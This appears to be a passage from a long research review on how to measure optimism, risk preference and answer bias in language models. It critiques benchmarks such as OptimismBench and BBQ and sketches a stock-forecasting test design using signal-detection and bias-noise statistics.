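- Source C has a 75.2% chance of paying $515 and otherwise pays nothing.

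Source A is the best choice for anyone without a strong taste for risk, since C is worth only $387 on average. B is worse than A whatever the chooser's attitude to risk, so including it helps detect models that answer at random.

The scale for risk runs from −3 (extreme risk-seeking) to +3 (extreme risk aversion). For each question, GPT-4.1 judged which levels would still lead to the right answer. Here the range was −1 to +3. A model with propensity $\theta$ then answers correctly with probability

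$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(u - \theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the range, $a$ sets the steepness and $A$ makes the curve peak at 1. Tests of ability typically use only the first $\sigma$ term, because more ability never hurts. The second term lowers the score of a model with too much of the propensity. The researchers estimate $\theta$ by finding the value that best fits a model's right and wrong answers.

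With the steepness setting from the paper's illustrations, the curve for the funding question gives a model at −2 a 17% chance of being right, a model at −1 a 54% chance, and an unbiased model a 90% chance. The curve peaks at +1, the middle of the range, so a slightly risk-averse model should do better than an unbiased one. Taken literally, the curve also gives a model at +3 only a 54% chance, although an extremely risk-averse model would surely take the guaranteed $500. The curve treats +3, where the scale ends, as a real limit.

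To check the method, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told 12 models to have a given level of each propensity. In most cases, the estimates correlated with the instructed levels at 0.9 or more. The estimates of the models' default levels are less convincing. Llama 3.2, a small model, scored −2.79 for risk with no instructions but +1.33 when the prompt asked for no preference either way. For GPT-4o and o1, the curve fit the default answers about risk no better than a constant success rate, so their identical scores of −1.34 mean little.

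The researchers also tested whether propensities help predict mistakes on six existing benchmarks. They trained a statistical model on five benchmarks and had it predict which questions an AI model would get right on the sixth. Its inputs were ratings of the abilities each question required. Adding ratings of the required propensities raised the predictor's AUROC by 0.019 on average (p = 0.0068). AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks a question the AI model got right above one it got wrong. When the training data included questions from all six benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015 and not statistically significant.

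The result supports the idea that propensities affect performance. But the added ratings describe the questions, not the models, so the result doesn't show that a model's measured risk aversion predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the method to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, conscientiousness and need for power. GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 questions, each with an intended range, and GPT-5.1 judged the range for each question without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%. This agreement shows only that two AI models apply the scales similarly. The paper provides no independent check of the ranges and hasn't yet used the questions to measure any AI system.

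Easy questions have a clear benchmark answer, which stock forecasts lack. But easy questions reveal a preference only if it is strong enough to make the model choose a worse option. A capable model with a slight preference for risk will still choose Source A because it is better. When the model has to choose between two stocks with equally uncertain prospects, neither is clearly better, so a slight preference can decide the answer.

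### Asking about an outcome and its opposite

An inverted pair is two questions that ask separately for the probability of an outcome and of its opposite. The answers should add up to 100%, so a tester can find an inconsistency without knowing the true probability. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, used such pairs to look for optimism in 16 models. If $s^+$ is the stated chance of success and $s^-$ is the stated chance of failure, their score is

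$$\text{Skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-).$$

In one scenario, a student has attended most classes but is still unsure about some topics. GPT-5.4 put the chance of passing the exam at 72% and, when asked separately, the chance of not passing at 20%. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so the skew is 72 − 80 = −8, which Cho and Koshiyama count as pessimistic.

Across 60 scenarios, 14 of the 16 models had a positive average skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored −5.1 and −7.7. On another 15 questions that stated the probability, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated the figure correctly and the skew disappeared. The models can therefore subtract a probability from 100, and the inconsistency appears when they have to estimate the probability themselves.

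However, the score doesn't measure optimism. The formula simplifies to

$$\text{Skew} = s^+ + s^- - 100,$$

which stays the same if success and failure swap places. A model that gives a 70% chance of success and a 45% chance of failure scores +15, and so does a gloomy model that gives 45% and 70%. A very optimistic model that answers 95% and 5% scores zero. The score measures whether a model overstates the chance of whatever event the question asks about.

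Cho and Koshiyama's figures for six models show how much this matters. The last column averages the two estimates of success, $s^+$ and $100 - s^-$.

| Model | Stated chance of success | Stated chance of failure | Skew | Combined chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
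| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

Sonnet, classed as the pessimist, rated success as slightly more likely than Gemini Pro, classed as an optimist, did. The skews differ by up to 21 points, but the combined estimates differ by only about 5. Cho and Koshiyama recognise the problem in GPT-5.4-mini, which they say inflates both probabilities instead of being optimistic, but they still count it among the 14 optimists.

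The combined estimate in the last column averages the two wordings, as Dong and colleagues did to measure reluctance to use a tool. The skew is the difference between the wordings, so it measures a preference for high numbers or for "yes", which a tester would normally want to remove.

An earlier test on real forecasting questions supports this reading. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) found that a model's probabilities for an event and its reverse added up to well below 100%. The skew would be negative, but the paper attributes it to a bias towards low probabilities. This bias also made the model look accurate, because most of the events didn't happen.

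The skew also changes sign with the type of question. When Cho and Koshiyama asked how strongly models recommended acting and not acting, six of seven models had negative scores, from −13 to −70. When they asked how significant the opportunities and the risks were, all seven scored between +16 and +42. Cho and Koshiyama interpret the first result as caution and the second as optimism. A simpler explanation is that the models recommended neither option strongly and considered both opportunities and risks significant.

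Comparing models before and after further training is more informative. Cho and Koshiyama compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further as assistants. The skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. The two models in each pair share the same architecture and initial training, so the comparison holds much of their knowledge constant. But further training also teaches models to follow instructions, and two of the Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time.

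A rise in the skew can be an improvement. The smallest Llama model's probabilities for success and failure added up to 66% before further training and 107% afterwards. Its skew rose by 41 points, but its answers became more consistent because the total moved closer to 100%.

Cho and Koshiyama wrote all 60 scenarios, replaced those on which models barely disagreed, and reviewed pairs whose answers added up to more than 120% or less than 80% on average. The selection therefore depended partly on the quantity they wanted to measure. Each scenario also had only one positive and one negative question, although changing the system prompt and temperature didn't reverse the results.

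Inverted pairs remain useful if the tester also reports the combined estimate. With invented scenarios, that estimate can show that one model is more hopeful than another about whether a student will pass, but not which model is right, because nobody knows how many such students pass. If the questions are about real stocks, the tester can compare the estimate with a base rate.

### Questions with the evidence removed

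Another approach is to remove everything that could justify one answer over another. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this to correct models' answers on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The researchers replaced the review with a "content-free" input such as "N/A" and recorded the model's probabilities. An unbiased model should give "positive" and "negative" equal probability. The correction divides each answer's probability for a real review by its probability for the content-free input, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

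Suppose a model gives "N/A" a 70% chance of being positive and a real review 60%. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "negative". After rescaling these to sum to 1, the review has only a 39% chance of being positive, so its label changes from positive to negative. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs and found that the bias depended on the prompt's format, its examples and their order.

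Later researchers found that these inputs aren't neutral. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023), correcting GPT-J's answers about sentiment with "N/A" pushed them towards "positive", which would happen if the model treated "N/A" as slightly negative. Random English words worked better. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a different failure in a task where the model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, so the model tends to answer yes. The paper instead estimates the bias from the model's average answers to a batch of real questions.

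Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, take a similar average over about 100 real questions in which each answer option is correct equally often. They compared the methods on two versions of Llama 3.1-8B. For the base version, the correction with empty inputs raised accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points on two-choice questions but lowered it by 9.5 to 14 points on four-choice questions, where it also made the model's answers more one-sided.

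The corrections seldom transferred to other settings. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the original benefit, which happened in 22% of transfers to another dataset and in about 10% of transfers to another model or another prompt format. A lean towards "up" measured on empty prompts could therefore be quite different from the lean on real companies. Near-unpredictable tasks avoid this problem because the prompt looks like an ordinary question but contains almost no useful evidence.

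Tests of social bias remove the evidence more naturally. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes ambiguous questions, whose answer isn't in the text. For instance, a text might mention only that a grandfather and his grandson were booking a taxi by phone, and the question might be which of them found it difficult. The right answer to these questions is always "unknown", so a model that names the grandfather may be relying on a stereotype. Removing the text altogether gave very similar results for UnifiedQA, one of the models tested.

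The bias score for these questions is

$$\left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}\right)\left(\frac{2N_{\text{stereotype}}}{N_{\text{stereotype}} + N_{\text{opposite}}} - 1\right),$$

where the second part compares the answers that fit the stereotype with those that go against it. Suppose one model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 questions, follows the stereotype in 15 and goes against it in 5. Another never says "unknown" and splits its answers 55 to 45. Both score 0.10, although the first model follows the stereotype three times as often as it goes against it and the second has only a slight lean. A model can thus lower its score by recognising more of the ambiguous questions, even if its guesses are as biased as before. Forcing every model to choose would remove this effect.

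The test is still in use. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) uses its score to study models compressed to run with less memory, and *PakBBQ* (2025) adapts the questions for Pakistan. An Indian version, *BharatBBQ* (2025), adds a check similar to an inverted pair, counting a stereotype only if the model picks the stereotyped group for the negative question and the other group for the non-negative one. A model that picks the same group both times may just favor the word for that group. The same check would work for stocks, because a model that names the larger company as both the likely winner and the likely loser isn't consistently favoring large companies.

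### Separating skill and bias with statistics

Evaluators could also keep tasks that reward skill and estimate skill and bias together. The stock tests by Guo and colleagues, which kept only cases where the evidence pointed towards the outcome, provide an example. Claude Fable 5 got the direction right 79.4% of the time and predicted gains in 69.2% of cases, although only 51% of the stocks rose. With accuracy $a$, share of "up" calls $q$ and base rate $p$, the hit and false-alarm rates are

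$$H = \frac{a + q - (1-p)}{2p}, \qquad F = \frac{q + (1-p) - a}{2(1-p)}.$$

Claude called about 98% of the risers "up", but also about 40% of the fallers. The signal detection formulas give a sensitivity $d'$ of about 2.2 and a criterion $c$ of about −0.86. On these filtered tasks, Claude told risers from fallers well but also leaned strongly towards "up".

The same calculation helps to show whether training reduced the larger Qwen3 model's lean or improved its reading of the evidence.

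| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 40% | 2.2 | −0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 | 96% | 41% | 2.0 | −0.77 |
| Larger Qwen3, before training | 89% | 54% | 1.1 | −0.67 |
| Larger Qwen3, after training | 82% | 25% | 1.6 | −0.12 |

On this account, the training did both. The model became better at telling risers from fallers, and most of its lean disappeared.

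These estimates are fragile, though. For GLM-5.3, the published figures imply an impossible hit rate of slightly over 100%. Rounding probably explains this, but $d'$ and $c$ grow without limit as the hit rate approaches 100%, so a small rounding error can change them greatly. Guo and colleagues also count a forecast of exactly zero as wrong, which would slightly inflate the false-alarm rate for any model that makes such forecasts.

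A bigger problem is the assumption that the evidence is equally spread out for risers and fallers, which didn't hold for any of the models Cacioli tested. If Claude's evidence were 1.7 times as spread out for fallers as for risers, the same hit and false-alarm rates would put its threshold about 0.45 standard deviations below the midpoint between the two groups' averages (measured on the fallers' scale), instead of 0.86. If the evidence were 1.7 times as spread out for risers as for fallers, the threshold would be about 1.56 below the midpoint. Claude leans towards "up" in all three cases, but the largest estimate of the lean is more than three times the smallest.

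It also helps if changing how readily a model gives a certain answer (its criterion) doesn't change its sensitivity, but this is only roughly true. When Laubrock used prompts to shift the criterion, it changed reliably in all 14 comparisons where it had room to change, and sensitivity changed reliably in 3 of them.

Probability forecasts allow a more detailed separation. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, explain their method with a forecaster who predicts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. With no other information, the forecaster should say 25%. Someone who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation reflects information. Someone who mistakenly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. Someone who reacts to an unrelated toss will also switch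 between 50% and 0%, but this variation is noise.

The model treats an event as happening when a hidden variable, with a variance of 1, is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect reading $Z$ of that variable. Bias $\mu$ shifts the average reading, information $\gamma$ is how much the reading varies together with the hidden variable, and noise $\delta$ is the rest of the reading's variance. The reported probability $r$ is then

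$$r = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Z}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability.

Satopää and colleagues applied this to geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training in probability, working in teams and selecting talented forecasters all improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to reduce bias. A tester who saw only that scores improved after the training would probably have wrongly concluded that it worked mainly by reducing bias.

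To separate the three parts, the model assumes that the hidden variables are normally distributed, that forecasters in a group are interchangeable, and that they don't know about their own bias and noise. The last assumption is essential because forecasters who knew about these faults would correct for them, and their forecasts would then look like those of unbiased people with less information.

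If the task is nearly unpredictable, $\gamma$ is close to zero and the calculation becomes much simpler. With $z$ as the inverse of $\Phi$ and $p$ as the base rate,

$$\mu = \text{average of } z(r) - z(p), \qquad \delta = \text{variance of } z(r).$$

For example, if 51% of stocks rise, a model that always answers 58% has a bias of about 0.18 and no noise. The model in the earlier example, which answers 31% for a random half of the stocks and 71% for the rest, has almost no bias and a noise of about 0.28. As with $c$, calculating these figures requires the base rate but not the outcomes.

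*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a related paper by the same researchers, found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Asking a model the same question many times and averaging the answers should therefore give a steadier estimate of the model's lean without removing that lean.

### What a near-unpredictable task adds

The main advantage of near-unpredictable tasks is that they require fewer assumptions about skill. On them, the share of "up" calls or the average probability measures Claude's lean directly, whereas the estimate from Guo and colleagues' filtered tasks depends on how unobservable evidence is distributed.

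This also works outside finance. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions about scientific developments and on altered versions with the opposite answer. GPT-OSS said "yes" to 18% of the questions where "yes" was right and 22% of those where it was wrong. Another model said "yes" to 93% and 91%. Neither could tell the two kinds of question apart, but their criteria were about +0.8 (leaning toward "no") and −1.4 (leaning toward "yes"). The questions weren't necessarily unpredictable for everyone, and the answers may reflect a preference for "yes" or "no" as much as beliefs about science. Still, the models' tiny differences in skill can't explain such a large difference in lean.

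The stock market also produces new outcomes every day, which can supply fresh questions. The questions from *OptimismBench* and the propensity battery are public, so later models may train on them, and developers could tune a model to do well on them. Questions about shares are also more like what people ask an AI model than a choice between a red car and a blue one, so a model is less likely to respond to them as it would to a test.

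Near-unpredictable tasks give researchers less control over the benchmark answer. The probabilities in an inverted pair have to add up to 100%, and $500 for certain is better than $400. No such rule fixes the chance that a stock will rise next month. If past data suggest a base rate of 51% but the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 54%, a model that answers 54% might have a tilt of 6 points or none. The gap between two models' answers, however, doesn't depend on the base rate.

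## Whether a bias found in forecasts appears in other tasks

If Model A predicts "up" for 70% of stocks month after month, it has a stable habit in stock forecasting. Its forecasts about exam results, product launches or its own chances of finishing a task might still be pessimistic. The fifth premise, that one-sided answers reveal a stable disposition, could therefore be true only of stock forecasts.

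To count as a general disposition, a bias should stay in the same direction when the subject, wording and date of the test change. Its size can vary. For example, a model might overestimate gains by 20 points for stocks and by 5 points for exams. But to say that one model is more optimistic than another, testers should also find that the models rank in roughly the same order across these changes.

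### Repeating a test and changing it

A model can respond consistently to one test and still behave differently on another test of the same trait. *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) treats stability, which means that repeating a measurement gives about the same result, as a separate condition from coherence, which means that different experiments agree in the way theory predicts. For example, a model that dislikes losses when it gambles should also be reluctant to sell shares that have lost money.

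Poor stability limits how well two tests can agree. If $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the correlations of each test with a repeat of itself, the expected correlation between the tests is

$$r_{xy} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}},$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the traits they measure. Yee and Koh cite a figure of about 0.5 for people who repeat a survey on overconfidence. Two such surveys would correlate at only 0.5 even if they measured exactly the same trait. They also report that people's descriptions of their own risk aversion correlate at only about 0.3 with their choices when money is at stake, and some of that disagreement may be noise.

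A tester can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times and average away most of the noise. If two tests still rank models differently, they are probably measuring different things.

### Claude and DeepSeek change places

On OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama classify the two larger Claude models as pessimists and DeepSeek as an optimist. But in Zhang's live record, Claude almost never output Sell and DeepSeek often did. The table also includes scores for technology companies from Lee and colleagues' experiment with balanced arguments, where −1 means the model always sold and +1 means it always bought.

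| | Skew, Cho and Koshiyama | Preference for buying, Lee and colleagues | Buys as a share of calls, Zhang |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | +10.3 (V3.2) | +0.92 (V3) | 73% |
| GPT | +10.0 (5.4) | +0.13 (4.1) | – |
| Gemini | +4.2 (Pro 3.1) | +0.52 (2.5 Flash) | 92% |
| Claude | −5.1 (Opus 4.6), −7.7 (Sonnet 4.6) | – | 98% |

The order of DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude in the first column is reversed in the last. With three models, that would happen by chance one time in six. The reversal could also have several explanations that don't involve a change in optimism.

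One possible explanation for the reversal is that the studies used different versions of the models. Zhang calls them only Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and his record covers nine months. Versions matter, because Claude Haiku 4.5's skew was almost 14 points above Sonnet's. But a similar reversal appears when the versions match. Gemini Pro 3.1 has a higher skew than Claude Opus 4.6, yet in Tan and colleagues' test on mid-sized companies, the same Claude model predicted gains of more than 5% almost twice as often as the same Gemini model.

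Another possible explanation for Claude's record is that Zhang mostly chose technology stocks, and about 57% of their returns over the following month were positive. An unbiased forecaster could therefore say Buy nearly every time, so Claude could have this record without being optimistic. This can't explain why DeepSeek sold more in the same market, but part of the difference may be in how the two models react to a falling market, since DeepSeek became more likely to sell after a fall and Claude hardly did.

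The missing "hold" answers could account for the whole gap. The gap would disappear if DeepSeek had said Buy in about 60% of its missing cases and Claude in half of its missing cases.

Zhang recorded choices while OptimismBench recorded probabilities, and a model that says Sell more often can still be more optimistic on average. Suppose two models say Buy whenever they think a stock has more than a 50% chance of rising, and Sell otherwise. The first model's probabilities average 52%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the second's average 62%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If both sets are normally distributed, the first model says Sell for 2% of stocks and the second for 27%, almost exactly the shares for Claude and DeepSeek.

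The skew isn't a clean measure of optimism either, since it mostly reflects whether a model prefers high or low numbers. Because neither study measures optimism well, the reversal doesn't rule out a general trait of optimism. It does show that a label based on one task doesn't carry over to the other. Anyone using the skews to predict which of the three models would sell most often would have picked Claude, which sold least.

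### When choices depart from stated beliefs

A model's choices can also change while its stated probabilities stay the same. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, tested this with eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Each model completed 100 blocks of six investment decisions, choosing each time between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. In each block the stock was either good, with a 75% chance of gaining, or bad, with a 25% chance. The model didn't know which, but it saw the stock's payoff after every decision, so it could learn.

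Before each decision, the model received one of 691 images and described the memories the image brought to mind. Ten volunteers had rated how positive or negative each image was. The prompt described the images as unrelated to the investment. After seeing the payoff, the model gave a probability that the stock was good.

When the images were ranked from most negative to most positive and divided into tenths, each step up raised the share of decisions to buy the stock by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get an effect of 16.8 points, but only nine steps separate the lowest tenth from the highest, so the difference between them is about 15 points. Each step changed the stated probability by 0.03 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

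If $p$ is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is $10p - 5$ dollars, so it beats the bond only when $p$ is above 80%, which requires at least two more gains than losses so far. If half of the stocks are good, an investor who calculated perfectly and cared only about the average payoff would buy the stock in about 21% of decisions. The models bought it in 46%, even though their average stated probability, 49%, was almost exactly right. Their choices also failed to match their stated probabilities when Zheng removed the images, and when the prompt told them to base the choice only on their stated probability.

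Some of this may be due to a lack of competence. The models had to answer with one word, so they could not write out the calculation that gives the 80% cutoff. The images also had less effect on the GPT-5.4 models than on the older ones.

In the main experiment, the models saw the stock's payoff between the image and the probability question. When the probability question came straight after the image, the image had a small but significant effect on the answer. The stated beliefs in the main experiment may therefore have been steadier partly because the models were asked for them later.

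Even so, a tester who wants to know what a model believes and what it will do has to ask for both probabilities and choices. A tester who recorded only choices would have concluded that cheerful images made the models think better of the stock, while one who recorded only probabilities would have concluded that the images had no effect. Model A's "up" calls might likewise change with the tone of a prompt while its probabilities stay the same.

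In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found a much closer link in capable models. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for probabilities and decisions in 16 ways. They then used some of the model's answers to estimate its degree of belief as a single number, and used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, these predictions put two cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time.

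This is good evidence that one belief lies behind many of a model's answers, but weaker evidence about tilt. The main analysis fits a separate threshold for each kind of decision, so a model's bets would still be easy to predict even if it always bet only when its stated probability was far higher than the bet required. Smolin and Wilder looked at the thresholds separately and found that weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. The strongest model they examined this way, GPT-5.6 Terra, mostly did not. A tilt in its probabilities would therefore probably carry over to its decisions, at least when there are no distracting images.

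Agents may be less consistent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that, in simple grid worlds, a model's internal states often reflected the agent's situation more reliably than the agent's actions did.

### Evidence for a wider tendency

The best evidence for a general bias on OptimismBench is that individual models lean in a consistent direction across many questions. Cho and Koshiyama attribute 35.3% of the variation in skew to the model, 24.2% to the scenario and 3.7% to the subject area. The remaining 36.8% includes cases where a particular model responds unusually to a particular scenario. A second version of the analysis attributes 38.6% to the model, 20.0% to the scenario and 1.4% to the subject area.

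These shares imply that the models' scores on one scenario would correlate with their scores on another at only about 0.5. Averaging over 60 scenarios removes most of the variation from individual scenarios, so those averages would be expected to correlate at about 0.98 with averages over another 60 of the same kind. The ranking also held after translation. In all six languages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest skew of the 17 models and Claude Opus 4.6 the second lowest.

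But every one of those questions asks for a probability on the same scale, so the model's 35% share could come from a habit of giving high or low numbers. A pilot with seven models and ten scenarios suggests that the ranking of models changes when the question does. When Cho and Koshiyama asked models how strongly they recommended an action, instead of how likely it was to succeed, the rank correlation with the original skews was about −0.2. When they asked how significant the opportunities and risks were, it was about −0.1. Seven models are too few to measure these correlations precisely, but neither result shows the strong agreement found within the original test. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the bias isn't a single underlying tilt.

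Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) found a similar pattern in attitudes to risk in a much larger study, *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*. They tested 54 models with personality surveys, choices between lotteries, and real people's dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. They first checked separately whether each model could do the tasks and gave consistent answers, and kept the 29 that passed.

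A model's survey answers predicted how risky its advice was. A model that scored one point higher on a seven-point survey about activities such as skydiving recommended the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often. Five newer models roughly fitted the same trend. Models' choices in the lotteries did not predict their advice. Most of Anthropic's models were relatively willing to take risks in the survey and relatively unwilling in the lotteries. Models from the same developer also tended to have similar scores, so the 29 models provide fewer than 29 independent pieces of evidence.

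The lotteries also show how competence can hide a preference. With prizes of up to $10, many models treated the choice as a maths problem and chose the option with the higher expected value. Fish and colleagues had to raise the prizes to $1,000 or more before the models' answers differed much.

The held-out predictions by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues are weaker evidence. Adding propensity ratings slightly improved the predictions for 10 of the 12 models, which suggests that some of what makes a model fail on one benchmark also makes it fail on another. But those ratings described the questions, so the improvement doesn't show whether a model's own propensity scores carry over from one benchmark to another.

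Training a model on one subject can also bias its decisions in another. Zheng trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on positive restaurant reviews and another on negative ones, then gave both the investment task. The first bought the stock in 51% of decisions and the second in 42%. Training on positive and negative financial news produced a larger gap, 59% against 34%. Zheng trained only one copy on each set of texts, so part of the nine-point gap from the reviews could be a difference between training runs. Still, the review experiment is the most direct evidence that optimism in investing can have a cause outside finance.

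No published study seems to have measured the bias in several models' stock forecasts and then checked whether the models with more optimistic forecasts also behave more optimistically in other tasks. The closest, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task and to decide whether to attempt it when failure carried a penalty. Every model overestimated its chances. The models' decisions were roughly rational given those estimates, so they took on tasks they should have declined. But the forecasts and the decisions concerned the same tasks, so the study doesn't show whether a model that is too optimistic about its own work is also too optimistic about share prices.

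## Designing a measurement with near-unpredictable tasks

To compare Models A and B properly, a tester would give both the same questions, know the benchmark answer to at least some of them, and vary the conditions to see which ones affect the answers. The following design is an illustration, not an established protocol.

1. Pick 400 real stocks and ask about returns over months that begin after both models' release.
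2. Generate 200 random series with a known drift (average change), and add a mirror image of each.
3. For every item, ask separately for the probability of a rise and of a fall, and say how the answers will be scored.
4. Ask each question with and without the base rate, and in two wordings that present the information in a different order.
5. Put every version to each model five times, in separate conversations.
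6. Before looking at any answers, write down the main comparison and the rule for refusals.
7. Compare the models question by question, allowing for stocks that share a date.

This comes to 32,000 answers per model. The outcomes matter only for checking whether a model had any skill.

### Real stocks and simulated series

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) already apply the first rule to questions from prediction markets. They test each model only on questions that opened after its release, and they give every model the same stored search results. When they repeated the searches after the questions had settled, the results practically revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, despite date filters. Switching to another search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between models. A test of tilt should therefore put a fixed text in the prompt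 and allow no searching.

Outcomes from periods that a model's training data cover are hard to use safely. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, developed prompt-sensitivity tests for bias in forecasts of such periods, and none of the models they tested passed. Kong and colleagues recommend drawing companies from a list as it stood on the question date and keeping those that later leave the market.

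The simulated series follow

$$r_t = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the return in month $t$, $\mu$ is the drift, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise. With a drift of 0.7% and a standard deviation of 4.5%, the chance of a rise is 56% every month, whatever happened before. Nobody can find a pattern, so the tester doesn't have to prove that the task is unpredictable.

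A model given only 60 months of data can't estimate the drift precisely, because its best estimate, the average of those months, has a standard error of 0.6 points, almost as large as the drift itself. If the prompt states the chance of a rise, the model may copy it, as every model did on the questions with stated rates in *OptimismBench*. The prompt without the base rate is therefore more revealing, while the prompt with it shows whether a tilt persists when the model has the correct number.

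In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) tested four AI agents on simulated data. Each received 700 months of returns and eight possible predictors, and had to say whether they could forecast better than the historical average. In some samples no predictor had any connection with returns, and in others one predictor explained 1% of their variation. The last two columns give the results of applying the signal detection formulas to Liu's figures for 80 samples of each kind. A negative $c$ here means that the agent was inclined to claim predictability.

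| Agent | Claims with no signal | Claims with a weak signal | $d'$ | $c$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 1.2 | +0.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42% | 84% | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 74% | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 44% | 0.1 | +0.2 |

Sol and Terra were both right about 71% of the time and were equally good at telling signal from noise, but they differed in how readily they claimed to have found a signal. A tester with only real returns could not have seen this so clearly, because nobody knows which real samples contain a signal.

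Artificial data can still be predictable if its random noise repeats, so the noise has to be new every time. In an earlier set of experiments, Liu drew the random shocks from a limited pool of real ones, so some sequences occurred more than once. Some of the agents' forecasting models used these repeats to predict the next return.

The two wordings could also show the same series once as prices and once as returns. The prices would be a random walk (each value is the previous one plus noise). In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, Qwen overreacted less to random walks than to series without persistence. A model might therefore seem to extrapolate more from returns than from the corresponding prices.

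### What the prompt tells the model

Stating the scoring rule narrows down what the model is trying to do, but it may not make different models comparable. Liu added one sentence to the prompt for the three commercial agents, asking them to claim predictability only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% significance level, accounting for every specification they had evaluated. False claims dropped to between 0% and 3%, but the agents responded to the instruction with very different degrees of caution. Opus still detected 45% of the weak signals, while Terra detected 15% and Sol 6%.

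A sentence about earlier research also had a large effect. Terra claimed predictability in 34% of samples when told that market timing was very unlikely to work, and in 87% when told that research pointed to a genuine signal. These were the samples with recycled shocks, but the gap was still 42 points after Liu recoded the affected runs in the way least favourable to the result. On *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama found that one favourable or unfavourable sentence about a scenario changed estimates by a total of 21 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Company descriptions in a test of tilt should therefore be short and dull.

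The tester also has to decide whether to tell the model what its answers are for. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and score the business sentiment from −1 to +1. A second version of the prompt added one sentence saying that the score would later help predict the month's stock returns. For each month, they compared the returns of the highest-scoring fifth of companies with those of the lowest-scoring fifth.

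| | Purpose disclosed | Purpose not disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the model's training data ended | 1.55 points | 1.07 points |
| Afterwards | 2.27 points | 2.24 points |

The extra sentence helped only in the period that the model's training data covered. Cao and colleagues infer that it led the model to use patterns it had absorbed about later returns, rather than to interpret transcripts better. In another check, forecasts based on the informed scores became less accurate than those based on the uninformed ones after the training data ended. The accuracy measure in this check divides by the squared gap between a company's return and the average, so it can vary greatly when a return is close to average.

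The experiment can't show whether disclosing the purpose makes a model more optimistic, because sorting companies into fifths uses only their ranking. If the sentence disclosing the purpose had raised every score by 0.2, the portfolios would have been the same. The model also wasn't forecasting returns itself.

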